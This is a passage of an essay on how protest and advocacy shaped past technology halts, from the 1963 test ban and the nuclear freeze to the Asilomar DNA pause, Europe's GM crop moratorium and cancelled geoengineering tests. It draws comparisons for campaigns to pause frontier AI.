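Kennedy wanted a complete ban, partly to discourage China and other countries from acquiring the bomb. He feared there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Underground testing was still the obstacle. American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet government had vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver.

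Three inspections a year would have been much less likely than 20 to reach the site of a secret test. The American figure of 20 was based on visiting a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors chose 20 of the 100 at random, they would have a 20% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test. If a country carried out three secret tests, they would have a 49% chance of visiting at least one. With only three inspections, the chances are 3% and 9%. Intelligence reports could have improved those odds by showing inspectors where to look, and some American officials thought that even an imperfect system would deter cheating. The number of inspections needed also depended on the number of unidentifiable tremors. If there were only 50 a year, ten inspections would have covered the same share as 20 out of 100.

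The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, brought the superpowers close to war. Graham finds little evidence that it changed Americans' views on a test ban, but it did make Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach one. Cousins carried messages between them. He met Khrushchev for more than three hours that December, and in April 1963 he spent six hours persuading him that a dispute over the number of inspections had been an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a dramatic speech about peace and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

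Khrushchev now dropped his demand that any treaty cover underground tests. The three powers signed the limited treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Eisenhower had already offered a similar ban, on atmospheric tests, in April 1959. A complete ban would probably have failed in the Senate. A private count in May 1963 put it ten votes short, and the heads of the American armed forces supported even the limited treaty only on conditions that included continued underground testing.

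Testing then moved underground. The United States had carried out 89 underground tests by the end of 1962, and it carried out 726 more before stopping in 1992. The Soviet Union had carried out two by the end of 1962, and it carried out 494 afterward. Each country conducted more than twice as many tests of all kinds after 1962 as it had before. China and France refused to sign the treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty benefited public health considerably by ending most fallout, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. It also removed the most visible reason to protest. The movement shrank from the mid-1960s and did not recover its size until the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

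### Did the movement cause it?

The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that the public concern SANE and similar groups helped to generate was a key factor behind the moratorium, and that Cousins played a critical role in the treaty. David Cortright of the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre, goes further. He has campaigned for disarmament, and argues that progress in limiting nuclear arms has usually resulted from protest and organised advocacy.

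The best evidence for this view is what officials said in private. In a passage reproduced by OpEdNews, Eisenhower told nuclear weapons scientists that the government was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation". The opinion that mattered seems to have been largely foreign. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), Akalovsky, an American official, remembered big demonstrations in England in 1958 and smaller ones at home. Dulles worried about losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. Pressure from abroad would explain how a movement could influence American policy while few American voters thought testing was the country's main problem.

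Other evidence suggests that the leaders acted for their own reasons. Eisenhower did not negotiate during two years of loud controversy after the Bravo test, but did after his scientists told him that a ban could be verified and would preserve an American lead. Kennedy hoped to restrain China, and his envoy thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate it. The New York Review of Books attributes Khrushchev's acceptance of the treaty to the same pressures that had led him to put missiles in Cuba. Even Cousins's diplomacy is ambiguous evidence of the movement's influence. He was a movement leader, but also a well-connected editor who first went to Moscow at the Pope's request, and another trusted messenger might have done as well.

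The terms of the treaty don't show whether protest drove it. The treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, which fits that explanation, but each side could also detect those tests without inspectors, so governments may simply have agreed to what they could verify. The case for the movement's influence is strongest for 1958, when officials cited world opinion as a reason to stop testing. It is weaker for the timing of the treaty, which depended heavily on the missile crisis and on Khrushchev changing his mind.

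### Comparing nuclear tests with AI

With both nuclear testing and AI, prominent scientists warned about a technology from their own field, and governments feared that a halt would help a rival. The American view that a mutual test halt was sensible and a unilateral one foolish is close to that of Demis Hassabis, who would support an AI pause if other companies and countries joined it. The test moratorium shows that rivals can stop for a time without trusting each other. But its terms left a great deal out, and a pause on training the largest AI models could likewise leave companies free to build data centres and prepare for its end.

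In the 1950s scientists could only guess how many people fallout would make ill, as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes, but they could measure strontium-90 in a particular child's baby teeth. AI campaigners have no comparable measurement, because the disaster that most advocates of a pause fear, a loss of human control, has not happened. A halt to frontier AI would also cost private companies revenue, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons programmes and sold nothing to the public.

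Verification would also be harder. An atmospheric explosion spreads debris that other countries can collect thousands of miles away. Training an AI model happens indoors and leaves no such trace, although outsiders may be able to track the chips and electricity it uses. That makes it more like an underground test, which negotiators failed to ban in 1963 because they could not agree on inspections.

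## Giving a mass movement one simple demand: the nuclear freeze

The peace movement, which had dwindled after the test ban treaty of 1963, revived around 1980 with a new demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters called this the nuclear freeze, and some AI protesters have since borrowed the word "freeze". By 1984 the campaign had won nearly all its referendums, got a resolution through the House of Representatives and won the Democratic Party's backing. The two governments never negotiated a freeze, but in December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many participants in the movement count that treaty as its victory.

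### A halt on both sides

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, started in arms control as a typist at a research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down with the Americans insisting on seven inspections a year and the Soviets on three. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, she wondered why they had not settled on five.

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. That December, Forsberg told activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980 (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

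Forsberg argued in this four-page document that the superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, enough to destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour. They planned to build 20,000 more. She argued that the new weapons would make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis. Since the two arsenals were roughly equal, both countries could stop where they were without either falling behind, then negotiate reductions.

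The freeze asked both sides to stop, which dealt with the objection Eisenhower had used against Adlai Stevenson in 1956, that Stevenson wanted America to stop alone. Each country would also be able to check that the other had stopped. If the Soviet Union refused to join, or cheated, the United States could carry on building, so a voter could support the freeze without trusting Moscow. Waging Nonviolence calls this a "built-in safeguard". Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, adds that a demand addressed to both governments was harder to dismiss as anti-American.

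The freeze campaign's weak point was its claim that the US and Soviet arsenals were equal. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72% favoured a freeze, but roughly the same share opposed one that would lock in a Soviet advantage. An opponent could therefore accept a mutual halt in principle but dispute that the arsenals were equal, as the Reagan administration largely did.

The campaign kept almost everything except the freeze out of the proposal. Forsberg first wanted to combine the freeze with limits on military intervention abroad, but she dropped the idea. At the first national conference, in March 1981, some activists wanted to condemn Cold War militarism as a whole, but the conference settled on the freeze alone. In California, the businessman Harold Willens, who paid for much of the campaign there, got his colleagues to delete a line about spending the savings on social needs because polls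 suggested it could lose them nearly 10% of voters. The California measure passed by 52% to 48%, so the line might well have defeated it.

### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Her supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns voted for it. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Reagan carried 33 communities in the area on the same day, and that 30 of them also backed the freeze.

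The table follows the campaign from there. Most of the figures are Wittner's.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York | 750,000 to nearly 1 million people |
| August 1982 | First vote in the House of Representatives | Lost, 204 to 202 |
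| September and November 1982 | State referendums | Passed in 9 of 10 states |
| May 1983 | Second vote in the House | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| November 1983 | Endorsements to date | More than 370 city councils, 71 county councils, and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures |

The Vermont resolutions were nonbinding requests that the state's members of Congress press the president for a freeze. In the town of Cornwall, the freeze came up between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. One retired colonel in the state thought it "pretty silly" for Vermonters to advise the country on foreign policy, but the votes gave national reporters a story about opposition to the arms race from people other than the usual protesters.

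The table's lower figure for the New York rally is Macmillan's and the higher is Wittner's. Either would make it the largest political rally in American history to that point. The referendums that autumn covered about a third of the national electorate. Some 18 million people voted, 60% of them for the freeze, and Arizona was the only state to reject it.

The campaign drew on support that already existed. Pollsters found majorities for a freeze as soon as they began asking, and five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. In a Newsweek poll of March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. Americans had supported a mutual halt to nuclear tests by a similar margin in 1955. The town meetings and referendums added evidence that politicians could not easily ignore, because it came from voters in their own districts.

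More people supported the freeze than considered it an important issue. The movement's leaders described its backing as "a mile wide and an inch deep". Howard Lisnoff, who went door to door with a petition in Rhode Island, recalls in CounterPunch that a worker from a shipyard that built nuclear submarines signed it happily. Lisnoff believes the man did so because signing committed him to nothing.

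Members of Congress could also easily endorse the freeze. Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, followed in March. In August the House voted, by a margin of two, to replace the freeze with a version that the administration preferred. Supporters gained 26 votes in the November elections, and the resolution passed by a wide margin the following May.

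By then the resolution had grown from 16 lines to 152. It was not binding and left the president and the Soviet government to decide "when and how" to freeze. It covered only weapons for which both sides could agree on verification, and either side could revoke the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Representative Leon Panetta told the House that hawks and doves could read whatever they wanted into it. Within weeks both chambers approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that a real freeze would have stopped. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected the resolution that autumn.

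### How the White House responded

Henry Maar's evidence comes from officials' private advice to one another, held in the files of the Reagan Presidential Library. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge".

On 16 April another official, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue was likely to crowd out almost every other issue except jobs. He thought the movement would be very hard to neutralise completely. He also thought officials should not deride people whose views might rest on moral conviction. He proposed working through the news media and friendly think tanks to persuade the public that military strength was the better way to prevent a nuclear war. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze", because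 he thought it would otherwise fail to win over any significant part of the movement.

By the end of May the White House had an anti-freeze group led by communications director David Gergen and Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser. McFarlane told Wittner that CIA, Pentagon and State Department officials took part in a similar effort and travelled the country to speak against the freeze. In Wisconsin, White House staff telephoned the governor, sent senior speakers and placed newspaper articles. The administration denied at the time that it was campaigning against the referendums. It lost nearly all of them, which supports the finding in *Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) that the White House struggled to find an effective strategy.

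Reagan ignored the advice against derision. In October 1982 he said the freeze was the work of "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating honest people. In November he said foreign agents had helped instigate it, citing two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement. A declassified FBI report confirmed this the following March.

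Officials treated the churches more carefully. Reagan had won Catholic voters by one point in 1980, and in 1982 the American Catholic bishops were drafting a letter that condemned the arms race and talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. The administration avoided attacking the bishops and claimed to agree with them. An anonymous memo that circulated in December 1982 recommended stressing Reagan's opposition to abortion to divide Catholics who supported the freeze. Gallup found that evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by more than three to one. Reagan argued against it in his "evil empire" speech to an evangelical convention in March 1983.

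The administration and its allies also offered alternatives. Conservatives in Congress proposed a freeze that would begin only after both sides had cut their arsenals to equal levels. Activists called this the "phony freeze", but it appealed to the many voters who wanted a freeze and feared a Soviet lead. In March 1983, while the House was debating the resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield in space that would destroy incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous July, partly as a reply to the freeze.

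Maar thinks SDI let Reagan take over the campaign's momentum, because he too could now promise an end to the nuclear threat. SDI may well have had that effect, but it is less clear that Reagan proposed it for that reason, since it also suited his own dislike of nuclear weapons, as Maar acknowledges.

The change in Reagan's tone is easier to connect to the movement. Members of his administration had spoken of fighting and winning a nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, the day after Cavaney's memo, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against it, "I'm with you." By 1984 he was giving speeches about what ordinary Soviet and American couples might say if they met. His staff had been advising him for two years to take this tone, and they wrote that the freeze was the reason.

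### Why the freeze never became policy

Very few people control nuclear weapons policy. Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that state and local governments have no direct power over it and Congress usually has only indirect influence. A freeze needed an agreement with Moscow, and only the president could negotiate one. The campaign had shown that a large majority wanted him to negotiate a freeze, but he disagreed, and few voters seemed likely to vote against him because of it.

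Events then turned against the movement. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, which made agreements with Moscow harder to defend. News coverage of the freeze fell sharply after that year. All the main Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and their party put it in its platform. But the nominee, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue, and he lost heavily, which gave Reagan, who opposed a freeze, another four years in office. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of a freeze, because Reagan also campaigned as a man of peace.

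Meyer explains the decline more generally, arguing that people join mass movements when the authorities seem to be mishandling a danger and drift away when the authorities seem able to manage it again, even if the original demand hasn't been met. On this view, Reagan's gentler language and offers to negotiate eased some of the fear that had brought people to the campaign's rallies. The movement's success in softening his rhetoric therefore made it harder to change his policies.

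Macmillan blames the freeze campaign's lack of a militant wing, arguing that politicians therefore felt no pressure to make concessions to its moderates. This is possible, but militant protesters outside the official campaign were already going to jail in the early 1980s for actions at weapons laboratories and submarine yards. Experiments on radical flanks also suggest that militant tactics only slightly increase support for moderate groups.

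The national campaign faded and merged with SANE, an older anti-nuclear group, in 1987, but its activists helped win parts of the freeze through Congress's control of spending. In December 1982, Congress withheld money to manufacture the MX missile, which Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons appropriation. A 1985 compromise limited the missiles to 50, down from 200 in the original plan. Arms control groups won these restrictions partly by getting hundreds of voters in a wavering legislator's district to contact the office at short notice.

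Ending nuclear tests took longer. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton, but the Senate did not agree until 1992. By then, peace activists in Oregon had helped elect Mike Kopetski, who led the House effort for a moratorium. The final measure stopped American tests for nine months and called for negotiations on a permanent ban. Its sponsors attached it to a bill containing $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, the home state of President George H. W. Bush, who signed it reluctantly. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

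A halt to testing, one of the freeze's three elements, became American policy twelve years after Forsberg's "Call". The campaign can claim fairly direct credit, because the same activists and legislators pursued the halt throughout. But it passed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when supporting it was far less risky for politicians.

### Did the movement bring about the INF treaty?

The INF treaty resolved a dispute about missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and in 1979 NATO decided to respond with American cruise and Pershing II missiles. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20s. This "zero option" became the basis of the treaty six years later. The movement could have influenced the American offer, Reagan's willingness to pursue it, or the Soviet decision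 to accept.

Protest probably contributed to the zero option offer, but the protesters were mostly European. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and other capitals in 1981, when the freeze was still a local campaign in a few American states. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders pressed for talks early that year and that the administration was sharply divided over them. Most observers thought the zero option was a way of stalling, because it asked Moscow to give up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. If they were right, the offer was designed to satisfy public opinion, and it became very awkward to withdraw once a Soviet leader accepted it.

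Wittner argues that the freeze movement then changed Reagan's policies as well as his language. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Shultz was horrified. The remark is good evidence because Reagan made it in private and himself connected the idea to political pressure. At a Wilson Center event, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, broadly agreed with Wittner's thesis but differed on important points.

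Cortright, who took part in the movement, stresses that Reagan's approach softened before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so Gorbachev cannot have caused the change. Congress also used the MX missile as leverage. After the MX's defeat in December 1982, some members offered to support it if the administration negotiated more seriously, and by late 1983 the administration had accepted proposals for a more flexible position. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that protest can push American governments towards arms talks, including through Congress. That claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that protest produced a treaty, since the talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived.

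Other historians trace the change to Reagan himself, who they say had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that they neglect domestic politics. Both explanations could be right, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons and faced re-election had two reasons to start talking about peace. It would be hard to tell from his speeches which mattered more.

Conservatives credit military strength for ending the Cold War. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* describes their argument that SDI and the new NATO missiles intimidated the Soviet Union. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers", the Cold War would still be going on. This argument has some force for the INF treaty. NATO deployed its missiles in 1983 despite enormous protests and later traded them for the SS-20s. If the protesters had stopped the deployment,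 NATO would have had much less to trade. But deployment did not by itself produce an agreement. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, and the treaty was not signed until four years later.

Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three physicists who worked across the Cold War divide, give Gorbachev most of the credit. Their article, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (Physics Today, 2026), describes years of meetings between American and Soviet scientists. Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies that advised his government against building its own version of SDI because countermeasures would be much cheaper. That counts against the idea that SDI forced Moscow to choose between surrender and a ruinous race.

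The scientists also worked on verification. Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and kept the moratorium through 1986. His adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, agreed with an American environmental group to set up joint monitoring stations, and in July 1986 American seismologists arrived to install instruments around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev had been far warier of foreign inspectors. Von Hippel and colleagues say Gorbachev's openness had a dramatic effect on the House, which voted in August 1986 to restrict American tests.

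These contacts gave Western critics of the arms race a way to influence Soviet policy without first persuading Reagan. Wittner thinks the wider peace movement also influenced Soviet policy. Gorbachev often met its leaders, and in 1988 he said that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists and antiwar organisations. But he had a diplomatic interest in flattering Western peace groups, so his statement is not conclusive evidence of their influence. The physicists were also describing their own work, though they say only that they helped Gorbachev, not that they directed him.

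Meyer is more cautious than Wittner or Cortright. He thinks the Reagan administration returned to arms control under pressure from the movement, and that this gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. But he calls such results modest wins and notes that even influential movements get much less than they ask for. Politicians rarely admit to giving in to protesters, so Meyer recommends looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without protest. The INF treaty is not a very clear example, because Gorbachev's coming to power explains so much of it. Meyer also warns that arms control can calm the public while the arms race continues, as it did after 1963.

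Some critics on the left think the movement achieved nothing. Lisnoff writes in CounterPunch that the freeze raised awareness but "made no demands on power", and that it came to "less than nothing". NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* argues that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984, and offers boycotts of weapons companies as an explanation for the treaty. These critics are right that there was no freeze and that most of the build-up went ahead. But Congress did delay the MX missile in those years, and the growth of boycotts in the later 1980s is weak evidence that they caused the treaty, because Gorbachev came to power in the same period.

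Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest raised the probability of Reagan's shift towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the resulting treaties by 5 to 15. The estimates are rough, but it makes sense that the effect on the treaties was smaller, because they also needed a willing Soviet leader. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's position, the midpoints of these ranges (30 and 10 points) imply that his shift made the treaties about 33 points more likely. If the movement also influenced Gorbachev, its effect on the treaties would be larger.

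## Pressing companies and local authorities: gene splicing, GM crops and solar geoengineering

A nuclear freeze needed the agreement of an American president and a foreign rival. Opponents of gene splicing, genetically modified (GM) crops and solar geoengineering could press easier targets, such as a city council, a supermarket chain or a university committee. All three technologies faced some kind of halt without a mass movement first winning a national vote.

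### A pause that scientists began

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack was teaching at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York when he heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack worried that the result might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but his graduate student Janet Mertz dropped the experiment, and he later held off too because he couldn't be sure that his staff were safe.

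By 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Alarmed colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others, including two inventors of the technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

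Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because the request was narrow, few groups were ready to do such work, and most of those groups depended on one funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The letter also said the pause should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume. They still knew little about the hazards, but they had realised they could build weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) report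 that participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The pause therefore ended because scientists thought they could contain the danger, before anyone had shown how large it was.

The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in mid-1976, with four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out). The agency could withhold money from researchers who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

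Despite their caution about the research, scientists still pursued its commercial uses. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) also describes a breach of the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Critics of Asilomar complained that the scientists had treated the issue as technical and left out the people an accident might harm.

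### What the public added in Cambridge

Some of those people lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Several Harvard biologists objected, and in June 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, learned of the dispute from a newspaper article. He called public hearings, and on 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium.

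Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes the moratorium as covering all gene splicing in the city. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had helped start the controversy, wrote in *Current Opinion* (1976) that it covered only P3 and P4 work and complained that other experiments continued. The activists' account is probably right, since they were writing at the time and had no reason to play down their victory. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, this time unanimously (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*).

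Scheffler argues that the city's main contribution was to treat gene splicing as a public health issue. Discussion at Asilomar had focused on how to run experiments safely, while Vellucci asked what would happen to the neighbours if something went down the drain. Massachusetts towns had long held broad powers over health hazards, so this approach gave the council legal authority over research that Congress never regulated.

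The council appointed a panel of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides. They recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the panel's rules by nine votes to none.

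The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, including companies. It banned the most hazardous experiments, required weakened bacteria for all P3 work, and put a community representative on each institution's safety committee. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Even Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who supported these rules, doubted that a city could stop the research. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, she said that scientists would otherwise "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

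The scientists' earlier restraint had made residents more suspicious. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took it as an admission that the work was dangerous. Five years later an alderman in neighbouring Somerville asked biologists how his constituents should feel about something that had recently frightened the experts. An expert warning can therefore start a public campaign that the experts cannot stop when they change their minds.

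The Cambridge rules eventually attracted the industry. Some Californian biotechnology firms chose towns where they expected less regulation, but Biogen picked Cambridge in 1980 because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and because the political fight there was already over. The Genetics Institute moved there after meeting angry residents in Somerville and Boston. By 1982 Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. He privately told the firm's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge.

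### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted by gene splicing. Charlie Harrison, who estimated the effects of protest on several technologies, studied GM crops much more thoroughly than the others, spending 70 to 80 hours on them and surveying six expert historians.

In March 1996 the British government conceded that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people. GM crops arrived in Europe the same month, and in February 1997 scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. BSE and Dolly made news about food and biotechnology more alarming, though neither was evidence about the safety of GM food. Campaigners were ready to use the attention. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM organisms rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

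The protests against GM crops were small, and Harrison found no demonstrations in the late 1990s involving tens of thousands of people. Activists blocked ships, and some dressed as superheroes and occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading seed company. Others destroyed trial crops, often secretly, to make experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

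Friends of the Earth and other groups also pressed supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains followed by the spring of 1999. A shop might give in even when most of its customers are indifferent. Suppose a chain has a million customers, each worth £50 a year in profit, and 4% would shop elsewhere to avoid GM food. Selling GM food would lose the chain £2 million a year in profit, so it would gain by switching to conventional ingredients if they cost an extra £500,000 a year. Unlike the hypothetical pesticide halt, the switch has few committed opponents, because hardly anyone would change supermarkets to buy GM soya.

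Several governments had already banned individual GM crops in 1997, so the supermarkets reinforced an existing trend. Green parties in the governing coalitions of France and Germany also strengthened it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. EU procedures allowed a minority of countries to hold up a decision.

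No European body formally adopted this moratorium, and the EU denied its existence to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States, which complained to the WTO along with Canada and Argentina, dated it from October 1998. The WTO (2006) panel found that a general de facto moratorium had applied from June 1999 to August 2003. August 2003 is only the date when the WTO set up the panel. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the new labelling rules had come into force.

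The panel ruled against the EU in September 2006 and found that national bans on approved crops lacked proper risk assessments. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the EU could by then reply that the situation had changed. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year. The ruling did not persuade European shoppers or farmers, and in 2018 Europe grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

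Harrison estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. That seems plausible because the bans and supermarket decisions closely followed the campaigns, though BSE would have made governments nervous about food even without protest. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the campaigners' success to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking.

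### Why the United States took another course

American activists ran a similar campaign with negligible effect. Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital* compares it with the British one and looks for the explanation in the structure of the food industry. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brand names, so they had a reputation to protect and enough buying power to make suppliers change. The Sentience Institute likewise concludes that campaigners can influence a technology more easily when buyers have more power than sellers.

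European campaigners also had more governments to lobby. If one refused to ban a crop, another might agree, and the strictest countries could then hold up decisions for the whole EU. In the United States, federal agencies decided for the whole country. Harrison cites research which found that companies and citizens' groups both succeeded in about 60% of their lobbying in Europe, whereas in the United States companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%.

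Cultural explanations are also common. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* suggests that Americans trusted their food regulator and that their big farms were far from the places where they went to enjoy nature. This may be partly right, but a fixed difference in attitudes to risk cannot be the explanation, because the United States was the more cautious of the two about various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

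### The objection that GM crops were safe

One of Harrison's readers objected that almost everyone with technical knowledge regards Europe's restrictions as a mistake. The restrictions may also have done harm outside Europe. UNCTAD reports that the United States argued the moratorium contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in biotechnology products and impede research. The EU replied that it had a right to assess such products carefully before allowing them on the market.

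Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, but answered that he was studying whether protest works, not whether the protesters are right, and that worries about AI seem better founded. This is a fair defence of the study, but campaigners still have a problem. Opposition to GM food grew after a cattle disease and a cloned sheep, so a protest's success is very weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is. Campaigners who present the GM moratorium as a model also make it easier for opponents to say that AI is another safe technology under attack. The scientists' pause of 1974 is less open to this charge, because the scientists named the experiments to defer and the conditions for resuming them. The pause did little harm even though the danger turned out to be small.

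### Two cancelled experiments in solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere. A British project called SPICE planned to test part of the equipment by pumping water through a hose to a tethered balloon. Its organisers announced the test in mid-September 2011 and, after bad publicity, postponed it on 26 September. Later that day the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter against it, which more than 50 groups eventually signed. The organisers cancelled the test in April 2012.

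The letter came too late to cause the postponement, although the organisers had expected opposition. The project's principal scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest that arose when some of the project's engineers applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon. Harrison thinks protest played a modest role, raising the probability of cancellation by 10 to 30 percentage points.

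His estimate for SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment, is 30 to 60 points. In 2021 its researchers planned a trial flight over northern Sweden that would release no particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups sent a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. About a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The timing is the main evidence that the letter mattered, and it is fairly persuasive, though the committee was already reviewing the flight.

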